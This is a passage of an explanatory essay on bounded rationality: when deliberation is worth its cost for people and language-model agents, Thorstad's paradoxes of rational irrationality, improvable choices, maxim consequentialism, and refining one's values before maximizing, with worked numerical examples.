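Extra computation also does harm in practice, not only in invented cases like the sirens and the exaggerated calculation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, studied language-model agents on tasks such as answering questions, writing code and shopping online. At any step, an agent could either act on its first choice or do extra computation, for example by simulating several actions and picking the one that seemed best. The researchers measured the value of the extra computation as the difference it made to the final result, leaving aside the resources it used. In the classical theory this value can't be negative, but they found that it often was. They attribute this to using the same model both to propose actions and to evaluate them.

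Many systems save computation by using extra computation only when the model is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this policy in six environments with three models, using a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about its next words. In some combinations of model and environment, extra computation helped more when uncertainty was high, and in others it helped less or did harm. On a fact-checking task, the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation was −0.16 for one model and +0.43 for another.

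A measure of uncertainty may not be enough to decide when an agent should deliberate longer, because it can be the same for different reasons. If the agent has several workable options, as it often does when writing code, simulating them shows which is best. If it lacks a crucial piece of evidence, simulations only elaborate on its guesses. In the environments where uncertainty was most informative, a rule that used it in the wrong direction lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points and did worse than never using the extra computation.

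The researchers measured the value of extra computation directly by triggering it at random steps and running the task forward from the same point with and without it. They then trained a simple rule to predict when extra computation would help, using features of the situation such as how many steps the agent had taken. This rule gave a better overall balance between success and computation used than rules that assumed a given feature always raises or always lowers the benefit. However, the agent needs practice in each kind of task before it can tell when to think.

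### How people allocate effort

People also have to decide how long to deliberate, but they can't run a decision twice. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews two decades of research on how people handle computationally hard problems. People's effort and performance both vary with a problem's difficulty as computer scientists measure it. But people don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a problem deserves. Early brain signals also don't correlate with measures of difficulty that researchers can compute beforehand, which suggests that people find out how hard a problem is by working on it.

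In the packing experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues described, participants almost never used the full five minutes, although few solved the harder problems. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) reported, by contrast, that people worked well past the point where further effort improved their answers. Only a minority found the best packing, and those who did often found it quickly and appeared not to realise they had.

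Continuing to search wasn't necessarily a mistake. People can't tell just by looking at a packing whether a better one exists, and proving that none does can take as much work as finding the packing. Someone who already has the best answer may therefore be right to think that further search has some value, even though it won't improve the answer. To judge whether people stop at the right time, researchers would need to know what the participants could reasonably expect from another minute of work, and they can't learn that from the final results.

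*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It reanalysed existing data from three tasks, measuring people's effort by time and models' effort by the length of their written reasoning. The largest comparison used 400 visual puzzles, which people had attempted 4,091 times. The models tended to write longer reasoning for puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

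When Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models wrote more when they failed. The ratio of effort on successes to effort on failures was about half as high for models as for people. Some people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

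A set of intuitive reasoning problems gave similar results, although the human difference there was small enough to be due to chance. In the third task, which involved relations between things, the direction of the models' result depended on how Wang did the analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the main analysis compares different models on the same puzzle, which makes it harder to tell whether a model writes more when it is failing or just writes a lot in general. The analysis allowed for differences in average length between models, but repeated attempts by a single model would be better evidence.

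The study shows that people and models persist in different circumstances, but it doesn't show which of them is closer to the best policy. Giving up on a hopeless puzzle saves time, but some of the people who gave up might have solved the puzzle they were working on with another minute's work.

### How models divide a shared budget

It is easier to judge whether effort is well placed in an exam, where a fixed amount of effort has to cover several questions. Working on one question means giving up the marks that the same effort could have earned on another. The best policy is to work wherever a little more effort adds the most expected marks, and to leave a question when another offers more.

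Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave exams of this kind to seven reasoning models. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. They gave each model all the questions, the point values and the total token budget at the start, and let it answer in any order. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They then measured how the length of a model's work on each question correlated with the question's place in the exam, difficulty and point value.

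| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and did less work on the later ones, and this got worse as the exams got longer. How many points a question was worth made almost no difference to how much work they did on it. The five models the researchers ran on their own machines did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams, but only 40% in the long ones. Telling the models to plan their budget led them to cover more questions, but not to favour those worth more points.

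The low correlation with difficulty isn't a fault in itself, since a hard question may not be worth attempting. Ignoring the points is much harder to defend, because the researchers assigned them at random in that part of the experiment, so a question worth 15 was on average no harder than one worth 1. The models were open-weight systems, some of them small, and the strongest current models might do better.

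An agent can allocate its budget better by making allocation a separate task. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a controller reviews the work so far, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth its share of the budget and assigns it to a worker. Both controller and workers are language models, and every call to either counts against the same budget. The comparison agent had the same workers and budget but chose each step in a single call. On a test of rebuilding computer programs using GPT-5.5, the agent with the separate controller scored 71.5% and the comparison agent scored 63.7%. On three other benchmarks, covering proofs, abstract puzzles and long chains of reasoning, the average gain across three models was between 3.6 and 4.2 points.

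The controller judged value roughly and in words, without the calculations that Russell and Wefald or Hay and colleagues describe. The agent also differed from the comparison agent in how it stored and summarized earlier work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of weighing the options. The advantage was greater with larger budgets, where the comparison agent stopped improving. With small budgets, the controller could lower the score because it used so many calls that too few were left for the work.

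## Whether a suboptimal choice can be rational

An agent that stops deliberating at a sensible point will still miss some better options. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the venue, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She goes through the listings one at a time and takes the first that meets all four conditions. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards scheme because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate room at the top of her price range.

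Her method is satisficing, and it predictably misses some advantages. A room gets no credit for costing far less than $150 or for anything she left off her list, and a large saving can't make up for one extra mile. If she saw the two listings side by side, she would probably change her booking.

Some would say she made an error, because she could have had a better room. Others would say that deciding quickly is worth getting a worse room now and then. Still others would blame the standard she failed to meet. Thorstad (2020), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, argues that when people violate the norms of logic, probability theory and decision theory, "it is often better to blame the theory" than the person. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because some are about the booking and others are about how she made it.

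### The act, the procedure and the result

Suppose the room she booked is worth 60 points to her and the room she rejected, the best on the site, is worth 85. Over many trips, she gets a room worth 78 points on average with her method, and the effort takes away 4. If she compared every listing, she would get a room worth 88 on average, but the effort would take away 25.

| | Judged by what she could know beforehand | Judged by the result |
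|---|---|---|
| Her booking | Worse than the alternative: 60 against 85 | Could go either way, since a pipe may burst in the other hotel |
| Her procedure | Better than comparing everything: 74 against 63 | Worse on this trip if nothing goes wrong: 56 against 60 |

Results are a poor test of rationality, because someone who bets their savings on a lucky number doesn't become rational by winning. Thorstad therefore judges both acts and procedures by what the agent could know beforehand. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, an act is right if it has the highest expected value, with probabilities based on the agent's total evidence.

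So it matters how much of the listing she read. If she stopped at "six miles", she never learned about the price or the rewards, and the room she booked may have been the better choice given what she knew. Her booking is suboptimal in the relevant sense only if she had that information and didn't use it.

### Deciding how to decide

If we can assess her procedure, we can also assess how she came to use it. This leads to a regress, which depends on four premises:

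1. Ways of deliberating differ in how much they cost and in how good the resulting choices are.
2. An agent can therefore pick a way of deliberating well or badly, so picking one is a decision too.
3. Making that decision also takes deliberation, which the agent can again do in better or worse ways.
4. A decision is rational only if the agent reached it by a method that it had rationally chosen.

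Together, these claims imply that even the smallest rational decision requires an endless series of earlier ones. But people do stop at some point, as Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, so a solution has to explain why stopping is rational.

Thorstad illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The basic problem is to choose a number of dollars. A fuller description adds the procedures for choosing a number, and a still fuller one adds ways of selecting a procedure. Each description seems to improve on the last for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

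Some economists have tried to complete the series mathematically. In 1991 Barton Lipman showed that, after enough additions, the descriptions converge on a limit containing every option, including every way of deliberating. But this typically takes uncountably many additions, and the limit may have no acceptable solution. In one such analysis, Philippe Mongin found that a solution exists only if the agent's procedure leads to the same act in every state of the world, which would mean ignoring all evidence. Thorstad also objects that these limits have little to do with the problems bounded agents face. A saver who struggles to compare pension plans, for example, isn't choosing from an uncountable hierarchy of procedures.

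The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the agent should stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad replies that Elster assumes what he needs to show. Satisficing requires an aspiration level, a rule for adjusting it and an order of search, and people often deliberate about all three.

### Rational irrationality

The regress links the rationality of a decision to the rationality of the method behind it. The same link creates a second puzzle, which Thorstad calls the problem of rational irrationality. In the hotel example, three claims are all plausible:

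- It is rational for the shopper to decide by satisficing.
- Satisficing leads her to book the worse room.
- It is irrational to book the worse room when her evidence favours another.

It follows that rational deliberation can lead to an irrational act. The economist Frank Knight accepted this in 1921, writing that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Most philosophers want to avoid this paradoxical conclusion.

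Psychologists and economists have argued that poor people borrow too much partly because urgent problems take up most of their attention. Thorstad imagines a mother who is busy working out how to pay for food and electricity. She takes out a loan with little thought about its long-term cost, can't repay it, and is evicted with her family. She may have divided her attention as well as anyone could, but the loan was still a disastrous choice.

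Theorists of bounded rationality usually hold that an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation. On this view, which Thorstad calls the way of indirection, the shopper's booking is rational because she used a rational method to choose it. Thorstad finds the idea in the later work of Simon, who defines behaviour as procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

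Thorstad objects that this rules out giving different verdicts on different parts of the same episode. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

People who wrongly answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem often seem to sense that they might be wrong. They take longer and feel less confident than they do on similar puzzles without a tempting wrong answer. But nobody can check every quick judgement, so even a sensible policy for deciding when to check will let some errors through. Thorstad concludes that people in such cases can manage their thinking rationally while still reasoning badly and forming an irrational belief. A defender of indirection has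 to say that if they managed their thinking rationally, "10 cents" was a rational answer.

A different solution, which Thorstad calls the way of weakening, is to lower the standard for acts. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. The shopper's room met all her conditions, so on this view both her act and her method were rational.

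Slote applied the idea to someone who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad replies that turning down free money is hard to defend, since she could at least give it to charity. Lowering the standard also fails to explain why people usually want to correct such choices when someone points out the problem. And it doesn't cover the mother's loan, which was not good enough by any ordinary standard.

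Thorstad adds that her family could reasonably blame her for the loan, and that they could do so only if she had acted irrationally. This argument is weaker, because people also blame each other for selfish acts that are rational.

### Judging each level separately

In his own solution, the way of level separation, Thorstad accepts all three claims about the shopper and denies that they conflict. Booking a room is rational only if no other available room has a higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational only if no other available way of deliberating has a higher expected utility. The effort of deliberating counts in the comparison between procedures but not between rooms. In the example above, the shopper's procedure has a higher expected utility than the alternative (74 to 63), but the room she booked has a lower one (60 to 85), so she deliberated rationally and acted irrationally.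 Knight's remark sounds paradoxical because it doesn't separate these two judgments.

Thorstad also argues that theorists should pay at least as much attention to procedures as to acts. This can affect what we think people deserve. Suppose someone believes that society owes housing only to people who didn't become homeless through their own irrational choices. On that view, the mother has no claim to a home if the relevant choice is the loan, but she does if it is how she divided her attention.

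Level separation also blocks the regress, because it rejects the premise that a decision is rational only if the agent rationally chose the method behind it. Each decision has its own best answer, whatever happened at the level above. An agent faces only the levels at which it can choose something, which for people may be the first two or three. At a higher level, the best option may be not to deliberate. People also don't have to represent these levels to themselves, since they may handle them largely through feelings of doubt or confidence about their own thinking.

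This is a good answer to the worry that no decision could ever be rational. But to decide when to stop deliberating, an agent still needs something like the approximate stopping rules that computer scientists use.

The most serious objection concerns how demanding the standard for procedures is. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Thorstad's later book on inquiry, Z Quanbeck argues that this standard undermines the attempt to show that apparently biased thinking is rational. In the hotel example, the shopper's method beats comparing every listing, but to be rational it must also beat every other method open to her. If setting the limit at seven miles would have raised her average from 74 to 76, her method was irrational too. Few people use the best method available, so few would meet the standard.

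If we judge each level separately, the effort of finding a better method counts in favour of how an agent chose her method, not in favour of the method itself. Her way of choosing must then meet the same demanding standard.

A better reply is that rationality comes in degrees, which Thorstad allows. The agent's method falls 2 points short of the best and her booking falls 25 short, so she deliberated much more rationally than she acted. This reply keeps the contrast between procedure and act but gives up the simple verdict that her procedure was rational.

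### Improvable choices and mistakes

A government that taxes sugary drinks or nudges people into pension schemes needs to know which choices don't reflect what people want. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and could optimize perfectly would choose differently.

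Every mistake is improvable, but a choice can be improvable without being a mistake. Using a shortcut is not a mistake if the shortcut is optimal once we count the effort of thinking. Someone with better means, or someone deciding for many people at once, could still do better. Suppose a conference organizer compares every hotel on behalf of 200 guests with the same tastes. The comparison takes 25 points of effort, or about 0.1 per guest, and each guest gets a room worth 88, compared with 74 for the shopper on her own.

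Bernheim and colleagues prefer the word "improvable" because it is hard to tell whether someone's shortcut was the best one available. They tested three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical task, a person chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. In other tasks, the researchers cut both chances to a fifth, leaving a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30.

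People tend to prefer a sure amount to a gamble worth slightly more on average. They also become more willing to take the riskier option when the chances of winning shrink by the same factor for both options. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory. The question was whether these patterns reflect what people want or imperfect decision-making. The table shows what each method implied about the preference for certainty.

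| Method | Sign of an improvable choice | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | The person gets the odds or payoffs wrong | Misunderstanding doesn't explain the preference |
| Asking about confidence | The person reports low confidence | The choices to take the risk look improvable |
| Matching patterns | The same pattern appears in tasks with a right answer | The preference itself looks improvable |

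To check understanding, the researchers asked people to fill in the odds and payoffs before choosing. People took the certain amount more often when they filled these in correctly (75% of the time) than when they didn't (67%). But the check missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in a set of tasks with no risk, where people only had to work out which of two fixed payments was larger. Some people may have understood both options but not trusted their own arithmetic.

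People's confidence ratings suggested the opposite. They chose the safer option only 43% of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, compared with 78% for other choices. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked people why they weren't fully confident. People gave a top reason suggesting that they might have chosen badly for only 22% of the risky choices. For half of the risky choices, a top reason was that the option they had picked was risky.

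In the tasks without risk, people chose between two certain payments, such as $23 and "0.8 × $30". At first they chose the simple amount 64% of the time, although it was the larger payment in only half the tasks. This resembled the corresponding gambles, where 76% took the certain amount. But many people had mistaken the arithmetic for a gamble. When people had to describe the payoffs before choosing, the share of choices for the simple amount fell to 55%. It was 71% when their description wrongly included risk and 53% when it didn't.

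Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither confidence nor matching patterns is a reliable test in its present form. A person who understands the odds and still takes $23 over a gamble with a higher average payoff may dislike risk. If so, the fault is in ranking gambles by their average payoff. The experiments don't establish this, because a choice that passes the one reliable test could still be improved in a way the test can't detect. None of the methods can distinguish mistakes from sensible shortcuts, so they don't settle whether the person was rational.

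### Moral maxims for bounded agents

The distinction between a standard and a procedure also matters in ethics, where philosophers call the two a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Act consequentialism's criterion, for example, is that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In 1981 R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited powers of reasoning, who could apply the criterion directly, and a "prole" incapable of critical thought, who would have to rely on simple principles. He placed humans somewhere in between.

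Rule consequentialists respond to human limits by judging acts by whether they follow certain rules, and they judge those rules by how much good they would do if everyone adopted them. Critics object that this can require an agent to follow a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good, which the critics call rule worship. Adding exceptions to the rule avoids this, but the rule may then require whatever act consequentialism requires, which would make it no easier to follow.

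Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, propose that people should follow maxims they can override. They compare these to chess principles such as "control the centre", which good players abandon when they see a forced checkmate. An agent first decides whether an exception is worth thinking about. If it is, the agent thinks it through and overrides the maxim only if that turns out to be better.

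Suppose following a maxim is worth 0, and overriding it is equally likely to do good or an equal amount of harm. Thinking it through would reveal which, but lowers the agent's payoff by 3. An agent that thinks it through will override the maxim only if that does good.

| Stakes | Expected gain from thinking | Cost of thinking | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 3 | Follow the maxim without thinking |
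| +200 or −200 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100 | 3 | Think, and override if it does good |

If a friend asks where their weapon is, you might tell the truth without much thought. If the friend is ill and you believe they will hurt someone, a lie is worth considering. An agent who follows a maxim of telling the truth in this way avoids rule worship, because they can break the maxim when enough is at stake. Maxims can also stay simple, because the agent doesn't need to write every exception into them in advance.

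However, the calculation assumes that thinking always gives the right answer. Suppose the maxim is right 90% of the time, the agent's reasoning is right only 80% of the time, and overriding the maxim gains 200 if the agent is right and loses 200 if it is wrong. An agent that trusts its reasoning will rightly override the maxim in 8% of cases and wrongly override it in 18%. On average, it will do worse by 0.10 × 200 = 20 than if it had followed the maxim without thinking. People who are tempted to break a promise are especially likely to overrate the benefits, so there may be more reason to keep to a good maxim than this model implies.

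The account also doesn't explain why promises seem to matter in themselves. W. D. Ross described a choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to produce 1,001 for someone else. On this account, the agent should keep the promise if finding out about the extra unit takes any real effort. But an agent who already knows about it should break the promise, which is the conclusion Ross wanted to avoid.

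Deciding whether to think about an exception is itself a decision, so the regress could arise here too. Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate the calculation, perhaps using heuristics acquired through experience or evolution. They cite evidence that people adapt how much they deliberate, but leave open how people do it.

Agrawal and Danks also suggest where some maxims come from. Someone might decide whether to play Russian roulette by picturing possible outcomes and refusing if death comes up at least once. Death has a probability of 1/6, so ten imagined rounds lead to a refusal only 84% of the time, and it takes 51 rounds to reach 99.99%. The psychologists Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed that people should picture extreme outcomes more often than they occur, in proportion to both their probability and their distance from the average utility. With two outcomes,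 this rule gives each a chance of one half, so 14 rounds are enough to reach 99.99% (the paper's figure is one). Someone who follows this rule will tend to feel a strong aversion to rare disasters. It may be sensible to keep that aversion as a maxim even in unusual cases where the danger is absent, because checking for such cases is rarely worth the effort.

### Ethical theories as strategies under a computing budget

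*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) extends this idea from single maxims to whole ethical theories. In its model, the world consists of people and other entities that affect one another, and the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total welfare over time. An agent with a limited budget must decide how many entities and connections to represent separately (breadth) and how many steps ahead to look (depth).

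In their simplest cost model, with breadth b, depth H and a budget B, the agent must satisfy

αb + βbH^p ≤ B

where α, β and p are positive constants and p is at least 1. If all three are 1 and the budget is 120, an agent that represents 10 entities and connections can look 11 steps ahead. One that represents 20 can look only 5 steps ahead.

Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the groups. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarization immediately but cause resentment, which spreads through the network. In the table, higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

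| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, fails to foresee the later resentment, and loses about 0.32 in the long run. A moderator who groups the extremists and the connector together loses the same amount even with unlimited foresight, because that moderator cannot sanction only the extremists. Two moderators with the same values can therefore disagree because they simplified the problem differently.

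Kanwal and colleagues then interpret familiar ethical theories as different ways of spending the budget:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Adds up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Rules out forbidden acts first |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Does the best for whoever fares worst |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Acts on learned dispositions |
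| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Attends to close relationships |

They describe these summaries as caricatures, and some fit the model better than others. Virtue ethics works well as a computing strategy, because someone with good habits can act well without calculating. Many utilitarians could also accept rules against lying or stealing as a way to save effort.

Contractualism is harder to explain this way. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. Maximizing total welfare favours the first policy by 10 to 8, while doing the best for whoever fares worst favours the second by 4 to 0. Both people's welfare is fully known, so more computing would not reconcile the two views. Nor would it change the view of a deontologist who thinks that even an agent who could foresee every consequence would be wrong to break a promise. The model can explain why people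 with the same goals reason differently about what to do, but it assumes that the goal is total welfare, which is one of the points in dispute between these theories.

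## Refining one's values before maximizing

Someone who has to simplify a moral problem because of limited computing power may still know exactly what they want to achieve. Other agents are also unsure what they want. Suppose a woman has a week off and can go to the mountains, which she values at 10, or stay at home, which she values at 9. If she maximizes directly, she goes to the mountains at once. But she could go alone or with friends, and she hasn't thought about how much she wants solitude or company.

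London and Mohseni call uncertainty about one's own values axiological, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world. If someone is unsure whether to act on her present values or reflect first, they advise her to "refine, then maximize". This advice rests on a theorem that refining a best act has a positive expected value if refinement is free and certain other conditions hold.

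### Learning how much one values something

An agent can learn about its own values without changing its list of options. Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, calculated what this is worth to a host deciding where to hold a party.

| | Rain (0.4) | Sun (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Indoors | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

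The outdoor utilities are fixed because they mark the ends of the scale. The host is less sure of the indoor ones and thinks that, on reflection, each could come out up to 0.05 higher or lower, with every value in that range equally likely. If m is the expected utility that the host will assign to an act after reflecting, then

value of refinement = E[max over acts of m] − max over acts of E[m]

This has the same form as the value of information in Good's theorem. Reflection has a one-in-three chance of leading the host to move the party outdoors, but the two options are so close in value that the average gain is only about 0.004. The host could also spend the time on other questions.

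| What the host works out | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The chance of rain, which could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.0227 |
| The two indoor utilities | 0.0044 |
| Separate utilities for a downpour and for drizzle | 0.0008 |
| How good a party on the porch would be | 0.0011 |

(The last two rows use slightly different utilities. The last three correct errors in the paper's arithmetic, which gives 0.027, 0.301 and 0.006.)

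Working out the chance of rain is worth about five times as much as working out the indoor utilities, so this host should put off refining their values for now. Even when someone is unsure of their values, thinking about something else can be more useful.

Poh and Horvitz also distinguished finer descriptions of the world from new acts. Separating a downpour from drizzle tells the host more about what might happen, but the host still can't choose the weather. Thinking of the porch gives the host something new to do. London and Mohseni's theorem is about new acts, which an agent finds by looking more closely at the ones it already has.

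### Splitting an act in two

The theorem uses Jeffrey's framework of propositions, in which the utility of an act is the average utility of its finer versions, weighted by how likely each version is if the agent performs the act:

U(A) = P(B₁ given A) × U(A and B₁) + P(B₂ given A) × U(A and B₂)

If A is "go to the mountains", B₁ could be "go alone" and B₂ "go with friends". The framework suits this problem because the agent assigns probabilities to its own acts, so it can be unsure how it would carry out a roughly described plan.

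London and Mohseni describe an agent's view of a decision by the propositions it considers, the acts it thinks are open to it, its probabilities and its utilities. The unbounded agent has all of these in full detail and serves as a benchmark. The bounded agent has probabilities and utilities only for groups of the benchmark's acts.

A refinement replaces one act A with two finer acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are propositions the agent hadn't considered and exactly one of them holds if A does. The woman's list grows from two acts to three: mountains alone, mountains with friends, and home. Splitting an act into more than two versions takes several such steps. If the agent starts with a catch-all act for everything it hasn't thought of, it can also discover an entirely new act by splitting the catch-all.

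Before reflecting, the agent doesn't know what it will find, so the model gives it a probability distribution over the two versions' utilities, u₁ and u₂, and their probabilities, p₁ and p₂. Reflection may also change how likely the original act seems. Suppose the woman thought she had a 50% chance of going to the mountains, and after reflection she gives each version 30%. With the 50% for staying at home, her probabilities now add up to 110%, so the model divides them all by 1.1. Each version then gets about 27%, and staying at home gets about 45%.

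The theorem needs two conditions. The first, the refinement reflection principle, is that the agent's present value for an act equals the value it expects to give the act after refinement:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here q = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) is the probability of the first version if the agent does A. If the agent expects to value the mountains less after reflection, it should already value them less. The other condition, which London and Mohseni call refinement uncertainty, is that the agent thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ.

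### Why refining a best act pays

Let A be an act with the highest present utility, V₀, and let V′ be the utility of the best alternative. After refining A, the agent can take either version or the alternative, so its best option is worth

V₁ = max(V′, u₁, u₂)

The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, so

V₁ ≥ max(u₁, u₂) ≥ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂

If u₁ and u₂ differ and both versions have some probability, the larger number is strictly greater than the average. Since the agent thinks this possible, taking expectations gives

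E[V₁] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂] = V₀

where the last step is the reflection principle. Refining a best act therefore has a strictly positive expected value.

To see how large the gain can be, suppose the woman thinks she is equally likely to go alone or with friends if she goes to the mountains. She expects reflection to give each version a utility between 4 and 16, independently and with every value equally likely. The average is 10, as the principle requires. The chance that both utilities are at most x is ((x − 4)/12)², and she can always stay at home for 9, so

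E[V₁] = 9 + ∫ [1 − ((x − 4)/12)²] dx, for x from 9 to 16

This comes to about 12.3, compared with 10 if she leaves at once. Even without the option of staying at home, it would be 12.

She could also refine her second choice. If she splits staying at home into two versions with utilities between 3 and 15, which average 9, her expected value rises to about 11.8. But if those utilities could only lie between 8 and 10, she would gain nothing, because neither version could beat the mountains. Refining an act that isn't currently the best helps only if one of its versions might beat the current best.

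The name "refinement uncertainty" is a little misleading, because the agent doesn't have to be uncertain. If the woman knew that going alone was worth 12 and going with friends was worth 8, the condition would still hold, and splitting the act would be worth 2. She only needs the versions to differ in value and to be able to choose the better one.

### Learning and choosing

Refinement can help the woman in two ways. She may learn that the mountains as a whole are better or worse than she thought, and she may get to choose between two versions of them. How much each contributes depends on how the utilities of the two versions are related. In every row below, each of these utilities is equally likely to have any value from 4 to 16, so the mountains are worth 10 before refinement, and home is worth 9.

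| The two utilities | Expected value if she can choose the version | Expected value if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Are always equal | 11.04 | 11.04 |
| Are independent | 12.29 | 10.58 |
| Always add up to 20 | 13.00 | 10.00 |

When the utilities always add up to 20, she learns nothing about the value of the trip as a whole, and the entire gain comes from choosing the better version. When they are always equal, choosing between versions gains her nothing, but she still gains by staying at home if the trip turns out to be worth less than 9. The theorem doesn't cover that case, since the versions can't differ in utility, so its condition is sufficient for a gain but not necessary. When the utilities are independent, three-quarters of the gain comes from being able to choose between versions.

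That makes control an important premise. The woman may not control whether her friends can get the same week off, and she certainly doesn't control the weather. She can divide "go to the mountains" into "go and have sun" and "go and have rain", and she may find that these are worth 16 and 4. But the theorem doesn't apply, because she can't choose the trip with sun. London and Mohseni allow for this by noting that an agent may draw finer distinctions between states than between its own acts. The agent still has to know which distinctions it controls, because it will expect too much from reflection if it treats an outcome it only hopes for as one it can choose.

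The theorem also assumes that an agent who doesn't refine can expect only the average utility of an act's different versions. London and Mohseni compare choosing a coarse act to buying a bundle without knowing exactly what is in it. This fits a package holiday on which the travel agency decides who shares a hut with whom. It fits less well if the woman can set off for the mountains and decide there whether to look for company. If she would choose well once there, the trip is worth 12 even without refining first, because that is the average of the higher of the two utilities. Refining first then adds only 0.29, because it only lets her stay at home when neither version is worth 9.

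The model can represent this case by setting q to 1 whenever going alone is better and to 0 whenever it is worse. The weighted average then equals the larger utility, so the strict inequality in the proof fails. The theorem therefore gives the strongest reason to reflect before an act that closes off later choices. If the agent can settle the details later, it can often postpone the reflection as well.

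### When to stop refining

A second refinement can add to the gain from the first, and the proof applies again each time the agent splits a best act into versions that might differ. Since real reflection takes time and effort, London and Mohseni also consider refinements that each carry a fixed penalty c. Under their rule, the agent keeps refining as long as the expected gain from the next refinement is at least c.

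Suppose each refinement splits the best act so far into two equally probable versions, one worth more than the act and the other worth less by the same amount. This amount is 3 for the first refinement and halves with each later one. Each refinement also subtracts 0.5 from the value the agent ends up with, whichever act it chooses.

| Refinement | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 |
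| Second | 1.5 | 1 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The agent should refine three times, for a net gain of 3.75, and then act. If each refinement subtracted more than 3 from its payoff, the agent should never start refining and should act on its present utility function. The rule resembles economists' models of how long to search for a job. London and Mohseni expect agents to refine more when the stakes are high, when refinement subtracts little from the payoff, or when they start out very unsure.

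The rule is optimal under vanishing returns, the assumption that each refinement has a smaller expected gain than the last and that the gains shrink towards zero. London and Mohseni defend this assumption by suggesting that early distinctions settle the largest uncertainties. This is plausible when someone happens to start with the most important question, but distinctions can depend on each other. For example, the woman might enjoy solitude in a mountain hut and company in a hotel, but not the reverse.

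| | Hut | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14 | 6 |
| With friends | 6 | 14 |

She doesn't know this yet, but expects to find either this pattern or its mirror image. If all four combinations are equally likely, going alone and going with friends both average 10. Distinguishing only between hut and hotel doesn't help either. If each refinement subtracts 1 from her expected value, she would make neither under the rule, because the first one gains nothing. Making both would raise her expected value from 10 to 14, before the deduction of 2.

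Russell and Wefald's one-step rule for deliberation fails in the same way when each half of a calculation is useless without the other. Poh and Horvitz also encountered this problem. Their practical method is to calculate the net value of every available refinement, carry out the best one, and repeat until none has positive net value. The method assumes each refinement is the last before acting, which they admit is "typically invalid". They suggest looking two steps ahead when no single step seems worthwhile, which would be enough to help the woman here.

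They also count the extra time it takes to solve a more detailed model, which a fixed c leaves out. Ten yes-or-no distinctions divide a single act into 1,024 versions. The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best of these, but a bounded agent may not be able to. If its estimates contain errors, having more versions to compare also makes the optimizer's curse worse.

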